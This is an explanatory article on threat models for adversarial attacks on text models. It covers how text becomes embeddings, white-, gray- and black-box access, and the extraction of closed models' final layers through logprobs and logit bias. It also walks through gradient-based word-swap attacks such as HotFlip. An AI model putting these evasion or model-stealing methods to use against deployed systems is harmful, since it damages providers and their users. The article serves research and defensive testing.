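# Threat models for adversarial attacks on text: access to the model and perturbation of embeddings

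## How text becomes model input, and what a threat model states

An adversarial attack on text is a deliberate change to a language-processing model's input that makes the model err. The model may filter spam from email, label film reviews as positive or negative, or write a chatbot's replies. Research on such attacks is older than the neural networks that now perform most of these tasks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the earliest known instances to 1988 and the first successes against spam filters to 2004.

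How much such an attack proves depends on what the attacker needed to carry it out. A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and one judges a system's security against that statement. Threat models for text often conflate how much the attacker knows about the model with what the attacker can change. The software turns every text into vectors of numbers before the model computes anything, so an attack may change either the text or the vectors.

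### From a string to a label

A website might run a sentiment classifier on its own servers and use it to label the review "This movie is great." *Behind the pipeline*, a lesson from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the models people download, explains such a classifier step by step. It uses a version of DistilBERT that labels English sentences as positive or negative. DistilBERT is a small model derived from Google's language model BERT, with the same vocabulary.

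The server receives a string of twenty characters. It first normalizes the string, which may mean lowercasing letters, stripping accents, removing needless spaces or converting characters to one standard Unicode form. In an example from Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, BERT's lowercasing version turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". The same process turns the review into "this movie is great." An attacker who typed "GREAT" or "gréat" would achieve nothing here, because normalization removes the difference before the model receives any input. The normalizer is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, and systems differ even in how they treat a doubled space. BERT's software drops the extra space, while that of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps it, so the same edit can change the input to one model but not another.

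Next, the tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It keeps common words whole and splits words missing from the vocabulary into pieces. For example, "Hugging" becomes "Hu" and "gging" in *Hugging Face Transformers Tutorial*, a set of Stanford course slides (Oh, 2026). A single typing error can therefore matter a lot, because it may replace one common token with two or three unrelated ones.

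Each token has a number in the vocabulary. A Hugging Face notebook gives the numbers for the sentence "this movie is great.": 2023 for "this", 3185 for "movie", 2003 for "is", 2307 for "great" and 1012 for the full stop. The software adds 101 at the start and 102 at the end to mark the boundaries, which makes seven tokens. The numbers are only labels, so token 2308 need not mean anything close to "great", and there is no token 2307.5.

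The embedding layer then replaces each number with a vector. Many such models run in the software library PyTorch, whose documentation page *Embedding* describes this layer as "a simple lookup table". BERT's table has 30,522 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and 768 columns. Row 2307 is the embedding of "great". The review is now seven vectors of 768 real numbers, or 5,376 numbers in all. The rest of the network would still produce an output if any of these numbers were slightly larger or smaller.

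The later layers mix these vectors, so the network's output for each word depends on the words around it. A final part reduces the result to two raw scores, or logits, one per label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For another sentence in the lesson, about waiting a whole life for a course, the logits are −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive. The probabilities are 0.0402 and 0.9598, so the classifier returns "positive".

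| Stage | The review at this stage | Kind of values | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character string | "This movie is great." | Discrete | The user |
| Normalization | "this movie is great." | Discrete | The operator's software |
| Tokenizer | this, movie, is, great, full stop | Discrete | The operator's software |
| Token numbers | 101, 2023, 3185, 2003, 2307, 1012, 102 | Discrete | The operator's software |
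| Embedding lookup | Seven vectors of 768 numbers | Continuous | The operator's software |
| Network | Further vectors, then two logits | Continuous | The operator's software |
| Output | Two probabilities and a label | Continuous, then discrete | The operator, who decides how much of it the user sees |

The user writes only the first row. The operator chose the operations that turn that text into the rows below. The last column includes the word "normally" because some servers accept embeddings in place of text, and a person who runs the model on a private machine controls every row.

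### The smallest possible change

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designed to make a model err. The attacker starts with an input *x* that the model correctly labels *y* and looks for an altered input *x′* that the model labels differently. The definition does not require *x′* to resemble *x*, as *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) points out, but attackers usually want it to. For the film review, a useful adversarial example is a sentence that people still read as praise but the classifier labels negative.

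To search for one, an attacker needs a measure of how close the model is to making an error. The loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. For classifiers, it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the example above, the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.9598, so the loss is about 0.04 if the correct label is "positive" and about 3.2 if it is "negative".

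The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for every input number, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. For the embeddings of the film review, it has 5,376 entries. Xu and colleagues note that backpropagation can compute derivatives with respect to either the model's parameters or its input. Training uses the first kind to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the parameters alone and uses the second kind to adjust the input and raise the loss.

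With images this works almost at once. An image is a grid of brightness values, and the fast gradient sign method, which Xu and colleagues describe, moves every one of them by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

To a first approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so steps far too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. (Image files do store brightness in discrete steps, usually 256 of them, but the steps are fine enough that treating them as continuous costs the attacker little.)

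The smallest possible change to a film review replaces, adds or removes one symbol, so "great" can't be moved gradually toward "good". The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) lists this as the first of three differences between text and images. The other two follow from it. The second is that people notice changed words, and a spelling checker may undo changed letters before the model receives them. The third is that changing a word easily changes the meaning. If an attacker replaces "great" with "dull" and the classifier switches to "negative", the classifier is right and the attack has failed. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that many adversarial examples from methods that claim to preserve the meaning do not preserve it.

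The same paper holds that in a discrete domain an indistinguishable modification "simply cannot exist". This is true of the symbols, but not always of what a reader sees. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" are different characters to software but look identical in most typefaces. There are few such tricks, and they work only if normalization leaves them unchanged.

*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* concludes that gradient methods for images "are not useful" for text because they require a continuous space. This conclusion needs qualifying, because a text classifier does have a gradient at the embedding layer. But adding a small vector to the embedding of "great" will almost never produce any of the other 30,521 rows of the embedding table, so there is no word to type. The 2019 survey mentions two ways around this. A researcher can design edits and distance measures specifically for symbols, which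 gives a text-level attack, or first map the text to continuous data and use the image method there, which gives an embedding-level perturbation. For the embedding-level perturbation, the threat model should state whether anyone outside a laboratory could submit the result.

### The parts of a threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, divides a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that stating these assumptions makes a claim such as "this filter is robust" testable. Without them, whoever makes the claim can dismiss any successful attacker as unfairly strong, and a critic can trivially refute it by assuming an attacker with unlimited powers.

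Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals by the traditional types of security violation. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as letting an advertisement for counterfeit watches into the inbox. In an availability breakdown, the attacker delays or blocks other people's use of the system, for instance by sending messages that the spam filter takes unusually long to process. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts restricted information, such as the contents of private emails in the filter's training data. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, where the attacker wants to get around restrictions that the owner placed on the outputs. This goal doesn't apply to a plain spam filter, which has no such restrictions.

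An attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system (white-box access) to almost nothing (black-box access), with gray-box cases in between. For example, a spammer might know that the filter is based on BERT, and therefore know its vocabulary, but not have its parameters.

The taxonomy lists six capabilities for predictive systems such as classifiers. It lists four for generative systems, of which only resource control is new. The spam-filter cases in the right-hand column are illustrations.

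| Capability | What it allows | With a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training examples | Send mail that the provider will later use for training |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels of those examples | The provider's staff decide which of these messages count as spam |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters | Replace the filter's parameter file on the server |
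| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm's code or a library it uses | Tamper with an open-source component of the filter |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs to the finished model | Choose the words of the message |
| Query access | Submit inputs and receive the model's predictions | Mail test messages to one's own account and see which folder they land in |
| Resource control | Alter outside material that a generative model takes in while running | Edit a web page that a filter built on a language model opens to check a link |

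An ordinary spammer has the capabilities in the fifth and sixth rows, and sometimes the one in the first. Training data control is realistic in this field. According to the taxonomy, researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, on spam classification as early as 2008.

Results obtained under one set of assumptions are weak evidence about results under another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about robots, and it also applies to text. The success rate of attackers who shift embeddings measures a different risk from the success rate of attackers who swap words. A precise threat model can still be unrealistic. As *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out, the hypothetical attacker it describes "may not have any bearing on attackers out there in the real world". But a threat model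 has to state the attacker's powers before anyone can judge whether the attacker is realistic.

### Knowing the model and altering it

Knowledge and capability are easiest to confuse when they concern the model itself. Suppose a mail provider's spam filter is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. A spammer can download a copy, look up every embedding, compute gradients and overwrite parameters. None of this changes the provider's copy, and the spammer can still attack the working filter only through the words of a message.

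Vassilev and colleagues count openly accessible weights as a route to model control. This is correct for an attacker who wants to use the altered copy, but open weights give no control over a copy on someone else's server. Elsewhere they separate access from the ability to modify, noting that access to data, code or parameters may be crucial for strong attacks even when the attacker can modify none of them. The definitions in Xu and colleagues' review imply the same division. Although their white-box attacker has the target's architecture, parameters and gradients, in an evasion attack, which takes place after training, the attacker can change the input but not the classifier.

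Conversely, a user who marks junk messages as legitimate may shift the parameters of the next version of the filter without seeing them. An attacker can also learn more about a target without any power to change it. In a case from the NIST taxonomy, researchers evaded the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of the filter and using what they learned from it against the real one.

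An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute which small shift in the embedding vector for "great" would raise the loss fastest. To submit the shifted vector, the attacker also needs access to a point in the system that accepts vectors. The website's review form accepts only characters, and whatever the attacker types, the lookup returns one of the table's 30,522 rows for each token.

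## White-box, gray-box and black-box access

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about a model. They don't specify where the attacker can make changes. In NIST's definitions, given by Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Some gray-box attackers know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Others have data with the same statistical distribution as the training data, or know which features of an input the system uses.

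Few real attackers know everything about a system, and the taxonomy says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. The main reason it gives for analyzing them is to test a system against the worst case and to see whether a proposed defence holds. White-box knowledge includes the defences. Researchers call an attack adaptive if the tester knows about a defence, such as a spelling checker in front of the classifier, and plans the attack around it. The taxonomy calls black-box attacks "the most practical", because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

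### Where authors draw the lines

Suppose a company publishes the parameters of its review classifier but keeps the training reviews private. By NIST's wording, an attacker who downloads the classifier is a gray-box attacker because they lack the training data. Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, includes the training data in white-box knowledge only "in some cases", so the same attacker may count as white-box. The disagreement matters little in practice for an evasion attack, because the gradient of the loss depends on the architecture, the parameters, the input and the correct label, and the attacker has all of these. It matters a great deal in many privacy attacks, because the attacker wants the training data itself.

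*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), a paper on making classifiers tolerate misspellings, defines white-box access much more broadly. It classifies attackers as white-box if they have either the architecture and parameters or an unlimited number of examples labeled by the target model. Given enough time, a customer of a closed service could meet the second condition without learning any parameters, and would still be a black-box attacker under NIST's definitions. With enough labeled examples, this customer can train a good imitation of the target, but can compute gradients only for the imitation.

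Black-box attacks also vary. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun et al., 2023) describes black-box attackers as querying the model repeatedly, building a duplicate and attacking the duplicate. This is one of several methods. An attacker can also try edits on the real model and keep the ones that work.

A "white-box success rate" in one paper may therefore measure an attack that would count as gray-box or even black-box in another. For evasion attacks, the most useful test of white-box access is whether the attacker can compute the target model's gradients. Access to the training data is not required.

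### Knowledge and write access

Shayegani and colleagues also write that white-box attackers have the model's parameters and use gradients "to change the word embeddings of the input text". They thus assume that an attacker who knows the parameters can also change the embeddings. Their pseudocode for a basic attack relies on the same assumption. It repeatedly adds a scaled copy of the gradient to the input until the prediction changes, and no step converts the resulting numbers back into words.

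The survey's introduction is more careful, treating the attacker's access to the model and the "injection source", such as the prompt or a document that the model retrieves, as separate parts of a threat model. The sentence about embeddings is probably shorthand, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that gradients are useful only for shifting embeddings. Separating knowledge from write access gives four kinds of attacker.

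| | Can submit only text | Can write to the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the parameters** | A spammer downloads the open-weight model that a mail provider uses, works out on the copy which words to change, and sends the email | A researcher runs a downloaded sentiment classifier on a laptop and shifts the vector for "great" |
| **Does not know the parameters** | A customer of a closed sentiment service rewords a review and reads the new label | A client of a server that accepts embeddings in place of text sends altered vectors to a model whose parameters stay private |

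Most published attacks belong in the top row or the bottom left. The bottom-right cell is unusual, but write access there can make up for missing knowledge. The client lacks the parameters needed to compute a gradient, but can estimate one by the method of finite differences. For the seven-token film review, the client adds a small amount to one of the 5,376 numbers, notes how far the output probability moves, and repeats this for each of the remaining numbers. If the server returns probabilities with enough precision, 5,377 queries (one for the original and one for each altered number) are enough to estimate the whole gradient.

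Some earlier methods of copying a model through its answers relied on finite differences, which require small changes to the input. A language model accepts only tokens, so users can't make such changes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists this among the reasons why earlier methods did not work on commercial language models. Restricting users to text input therefore also limits what they can learn about the model.

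### Cases that strain the labels

Under NIST's definitions, a thief who copies the parameters of a review site's private classifier but not its training data is a gray-box attacker. In practice, the thief can compute every gradient on the stolen copy and test millions of reviews on it without hitting the site's submission limits or alerting its staff. The site still accepts only characters, so the theft moves the attacker up a row in the table but not to a different column.

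Now suppose the site runs an openly available classifier behind a secret filter that rejects reviews with suspicious wording. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and black-box access to the filter. Under NIST's definition, which includes knowledge of the defences, this is a gray-box attack on the system. A researcher who attacks the classifier alone may report a higher success rate than the same attack would achieve against the site, because the filter would reject some of the reviews that fool the classifier.

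The term "black-box" also covers quite different attackers. NIST's "query access" applies both to a service that returns only a label and to one that also returns the model's confidence. Suppose an edit lowers a sentiment model's probability for "positive" from 0.96 to 0.70. If the service returns only the label, the attacker still sees "positive" and the edit looks like a failure. If it also returns the probability, the attacker can calculate that the loss has risen from about 0.04 to about 0.36 and build on that edit, but cannot compute the gradient of the loss.

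Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples that the customer supplies. This changes the parameters of a private copy, though the customer may never see them. In terms of knowledge, this is black-box access, but the customer also has training data control and an indirect form of model control, which are capabilities that none of the three labels describes. The changes stay in one copy, like edits to a downloaded model, so they matter when the customer is the adversary, for instance someone who wants to remove restrictions that the provider built into the model.

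A company might also fine-tune a public model on its own data and keep the result secret. Shayegani and colleagues count knowledge of the parameters before fine-tuning as partial access. The attacker must first find out which public model the company used, and the secret model's outputs can help identify it. The attacker can then compute the public model's gradients, which resemble the secret model's more closely the less fine-tuning changed the parameters. An adversarial example found on the public model may also work on the secret one, which is called transfer.

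### What the outputs of closed models have revealed

Companies usually sell access to closed models through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which a customer's program submits text and receives the output. The threat model in Carlini and colleagues' paper begins with an attacker who has this access and no other knowledge of the parameters. The attack uses the last step of a language model's computation. The earlier layers turn a prompt *p* into a vector g(*p*) of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden dimension. A final matrix W then turns this vector into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

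*z* = W · g(*p*)

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension *h*. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192.

A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden dimension of one shows what an outsider can learn from this. Suppose the entries of W are 1, 2 and −1. If g(*p*) is 3 for one prompt, the logits are 3, 6 and −3. If it is 0.5 for another, they are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. Every output lies on one line in three-dimensional space, so a person who sees enough outputs can tell that one hidden number produced all three logits.

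For a real model, the researchers collect logit vectors for many random prompts and count how many are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. The count stops rising at *h*. Rounding errors blur it slightly, so they look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the collection extends in each independent direction. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation yields W itself, multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. (W sits at the output end of the model. It has a different job from the lookup table that turns input tokens into embeddings.)

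Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities ("logprobs") of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose, for example to discourage a word. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already shown that this bias exposes hidden probabilities, because the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely one reveals how far it was behind the top token. Carlini and colleagues combined the bias with the returned log-probabilities to recover four logits per query.

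With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models. They recovered the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for 4 and 12 dollars, which also revealed their hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. Despite the low cost, this took up to 20 million requests for ada and 40 million for babbage. On two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, for about 200 and 800 dollars. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would cost 2,000 to 8,000 dollars, but they did not extract it.

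Working at the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their singular values dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would push the count up. The guess is reasonable, but readers can't check it against the number that OpenAI confirmed to the other group, which is not public.

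The same paper shows how an attacker might identify the open model that a closed model is based on, using the set of outputs that W allows as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70m, a small open model saved at many points during its training. Even neighbouring saved versions had different signatures, so they could tell which version had produced an output. The signature would still match if a company put a secret instruction in front of an open model and sold the result as its own. A match is strong evidence that a closed model is based on a given open one, but a mismatch does little to rule this out, since slight further training of the final layer would change the signature.

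None of this gives the attacker the gradients needed for an evasion attack. Computing a gradient with respect to the input requires backpropagating through all the layers inside g, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to layers before the last. They also find no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. Their result shows that an attacker can gain slightly gray-box access to a closed model through its normal interface, but this is still well short of white-box access.

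Later work has found that APIs can leak other kinds of information. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 log-probabilities from one request to identify the number format in which a model computes its logits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that simple classifiers could use a model's 20 largest logits to predict, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the user's query had not asked about. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports the recovery of private content from the hidden reasoning of several closed models. These findings are more relevant to trade secrets and privacy than to evasion, but they make it harder to assume that an API reveals only its answers.

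### What providers changed, and what they expose in 2026

According to a blog post that accompanied the work on OpenAI's models, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers discovered the method in 2020, realized in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, and notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both made it harder to use logit bias and log-probabilities together. A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Logit_bias does not work now*, noticed that the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities.

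The fix made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is ten times cheaper with both features, and they describe slower versions that need only the bias. Finlayson and colleagues say that once anyone has mapped a model's output space, others can reuse the map to recover further outputs much more cheaply. They knew of no method that would work if a provider removed the bias. Anthropic had never offered it, which according to the blog post is why its models were not vulnerable.

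Access to log-probabilities is now uneven. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Of 813 endpoints (each is one model as served by one provider), 710 answered a trial request, and 164 of those, or 23 percent, returned log-probabilities. Most providers that returned them gave 20 per token. xAI gave 8, and Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks AI gave 5.

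The evidence for the largest companies' newest models comes mainly from customers' complaints. A user in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message from OpenAI's API, according to which reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer, do not support log-probabilities. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by switching reasoning off, but not when requesting output in a fixed format.

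Google introduced the feature on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted it to developers as a view into the model's choices. In a later thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers report that it stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and one says it also stopped working for Gemini 2.5. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt found it missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but working on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked Google whether this was a bug or intentional.

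These posts do not establish why the feature disappeared, and security is only one possible motive. But they show that a threat model for a commercial service needs to state a date and a model version, because a customer who could measure the loss last year may now see only text, while another provider's customer may still receive 20 numbers per token.

### The argument from secrecy

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. Because of this idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, designers of modern ciphers publish their algorithms. By the same reasoning, a company should test its spam filter against an attacker who has the model's parameters, rather than rely on attackers not knowing them.

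A practical reason to assume white-box access is that model parameters can leak. In March 2023, the parameters of Meta's LLaMA models, which the company had released only to approved researchers, appeared on a public file-sharing network. Researchers have also recovered one layer of commercial models through their interfaces, without any theft. Finlayson and colleagues warn that closed APIs may give providers "a false sense of security". Their warning concerns trade secrets, but a provider could also wrongly assume that a closed API protects its model against adversarial examples.

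An attacker who knows the model's parameters can ignore them and do whatever a less informed attacker would do. So if no white-box attacker could fool a filter by changing the text, no black-box attacker with the same freedom to change the text could fool it either. However, a failed white-box test does not prove that every white-box attack would fail. A careful tester runs both gradient-based and trial-and-error searches, because some defences make gradients uninformative while leaving the adversarial examples in place, so the first search fails where the second would succeed.

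A model's parameters are a poor substitute for the key that Kerckhoffs let the defender keep secret. A cipher's key is short and its owner can replace it in moments, whereas the parameters are a huge file that the provider copies to every server running the model and can replace only by training again. Keeping the parameters secret also does not provide a cipher's guarantees. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs that exist in cryptography.

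The argument against assuming white-box knowledge is that it gives a poor measure of present risk. Nguyen and Chen note that white-box attacks are harder to carry out, because the attacker must first get hold of the model or collect a large set of labeled examples. Attackers have succeeded against commercial systems with black-box methods alone. If the parameters of a company's spam filter are still secret, the success rate of an attacker who has them is not an estimate of how much spam will get through this month. Relying on that rate could also lead the company to spend money on the wrong defence, such as hardening the filter against gradient-based word swaps while real spammers get through with cruder tricks.

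Keeping a model's details secret gives some protection against attacks. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives competition and safety as reasons for withholding them. Carlini and colleagues cite the report and explain the safety reason, which is that attacks are easier with more information. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a model's parameters can be kept private, but the system should not fail if they become public.

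White-box access is not in dispute for an open-weight model, because any attacker can obtain the parameters. For a closed model, a black-box test gives a better estimate of the current risk, while a white-box test shows how much damage attackers could do if the parameters leaked. The white-box result deserves more weight the longer the provider plans to use the same parameters, because the provider cannot recall leaked copies.

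Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what the enemy knows, such as the contents of a captured manual, and gives no reason to assume that the enemy can also tamper with the sender's machine. A tester who follows it should give the attacker the spam filter's parameters, but would need a separate argument for letting the attacker change the embeddings on the provider's server. Without that argument, the attacker can use the gradients only to choose words.

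## Choosing changes to the text with the model's gradients

Researchers have mainly used gradients to choose words either by ranking the possible replacements for a token, or by adjusting a table of token probabilities and then drawing a text from it.

### Ranking replacements with one gradient

Suppose the attacker wants to replace one token in "this movie is great." The most direct method is to try every replacement and see which one raises the loss most. With five tokens and 30,521 alternatives for each, that takes 152,605 runs of the model for a single edit. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient, then uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement. The paper mainly attacks a classifier that reads single characters, but the same calculation works for words and tokens.

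The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate. If *g* is the gradient at one token's embedding, replacing that token changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote it with one-hot vectors, which have one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary: 1 for the symbol that is present and 0 for all the others. The estimated effect of a replacement is then the gradient's entry for the new symbol minus its entry for the old one. Both versions give the same number because, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, looking up a row of the embedding table is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table. The lookup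 has no derivative, but the multiplication does.

A toy model with two numbers per embedding illustrates the ranking. The current token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss is (0.5, −2), so the loss rises slowly as the first number increases and falls quickly as the second increases.

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from (1, 0) | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, −0.3) | (−0.2, −0.3) | 0.5 × (−0.2) + (−2) × (−0.3) = 0.5 |
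| B | (2.0, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.5 × 1.0 + (−2) × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| C | (1.1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.5 × 0.1 + (−2) × 0.5 = −0.95 |

The attacker tries A first, then B, each time putting the corresponding word into the text and running the model on it. The estimate for C is negative, so C would probably make the model more confident in the correct label. If neither A nor B changes the label, the attacker can keep whichever raised the actual loss more, compute a new gradient and look for a second edit.

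Ebrahimi and colleagues checked fewer candidates than this by using a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising texts at each step. They scored each text by adding up the estimates for its edits. The model runs only on the texts in the beam, so a beam of 10 and a budget of five edits take around 50 forward and 50 backward passes. An exact search would take around 50 forward passes multiplied by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. Later methods often measure the true loss of a shortlist before accepting an edit. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026), which uses such edits to train language models, uses gradients only to propose changes and then filters them by exact evaluation.

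### Why the estimate can mislead

The gradient describes how the loss changes near the current embedding, but replacing a token swaps that embedding for another row of the embedding table, and the gradient may change between the two. The rate at which it changes is called the curvature. The error in the gradient-based estimate of the change in loss is roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance between the two embeddings.

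In the toy model, A is about 0.36 from the current embedding and B about 1.0. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, the true changes in loss are 0.565 for A and 0.805 for B, so the estimated ranking is wrong. If the curvature is −1, they are 0.435 and −0.205, and B makes the attack worse. A's estimate is close in both cases because A is near the current embedding.

*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports this problem in a search for pairs of tokens that a language model represents with a chosen degree of similarity. For the model's earlier layers, picking the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. The researchers compared this to taking too large a step. They limited the search to tokens with more moderate gradients and rejected edits that did not lower the loss enough.

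A search can also fail because of the order in which it tries edits. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) describes a version of HotFlip that picks a position at random and tests replacements only there. In a two-token text, this version has an even chance of returning to the position where it just failed to find a useful replacement. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (2021) found that HotFlip performed far better with tuned parameters and a tuned search procedure than with its default settings. A poor result for HotFlip may therefore be weak evidence about the value of the gradient.

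### What HotFlip did to classifiers

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the character version on AG's News, a collection of news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. In one item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from World with 57 percent confidence to Science/Technology with 95 percent. The attack could change up to 10 percent of an item's characters, but no change could produce another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of the items, even counting only errors made with at least 90 percent confidence. An attacker who tried random character changes and watched the classifier's output did much worse.

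People could still read the altered text. Crowd workers labeled 600 items, half of them altered, and their median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the clean items and 85.71 percent on the altered ones.

The method was much less successful with whole words. For a classifier of film reviews, the researchers allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words such as "the". Using one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2 percent of the reviews the classifier had labeled correctly. In one scathing review, changing "good" to "terrific" was enough to change the classifier's label. Even with full access to the model, the attacker could rarely find a permitted edit that worked. Looser rules would have allowed more swaps, but also more that changed the review's meaning.

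### Optimizing probabilities over tokens

HotFlip compares real tokens with each other, but an attacker can also change the embeddings freely and then convert the result back into text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, computed a single small vector that raised BERT's loss when added to every token's embedding. At the largest size they tried, it reduced accuracy on film reviews from 92.9 to 58.5 percent. To produce text, they replaced a token in each sentence with the token nearest to its shifted embedding. They gave only a few examples of these texts, from the task of classifying sentences as grammatical or not. Changing "terry delighted." to "terry delighted;" made BERT accept it as grammatical. BERT also rejected "the bears sniffed" after it was changed to "a bears sniffed", but this was the correct answer because the new sentence is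 ungrammatical.

Rounding a free vector to the nearest token can lose much of the vector's effect. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, reduced this loss by optimizing probabilities over real tokens. Their attack keeps a table of scores with one row for each position in the text and one column for each vocabulary entry, so the seven-token film review needs 213,654 scores with BERT's vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts with 0. A score of 15 gives the original token about 99 percent of the probability.

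To get a gradient, the attack feeds the model an average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If a row gives 70 percent to the toy model's current token and 30 percent to candidate A, the model receives 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.8, −0.3) = (0.94, −0.09). No token has this embedding, but it changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can improve the scores step by step.

A model may respond to a blend of two tokens differently than it would to either one. The attack therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and divides them by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a low temperature, each draw puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the blend is close to that token's embedding.

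The quantity that the attacker minimizes has three parts:

- a margin loss, which reaches zero once the model prefers a wrong label by a set margin
- a fluency penalty, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable
- a similarity penalty, which is high when the new text's meaning, as another model represents it, differs from the original's

After 100 steps, the attacker draws complete texts from the final probabilities and runs the classifier on each, stopping when it misclassifies one or after 100 draws. This check is necessary because some draws fail even when the optimization has gone well.

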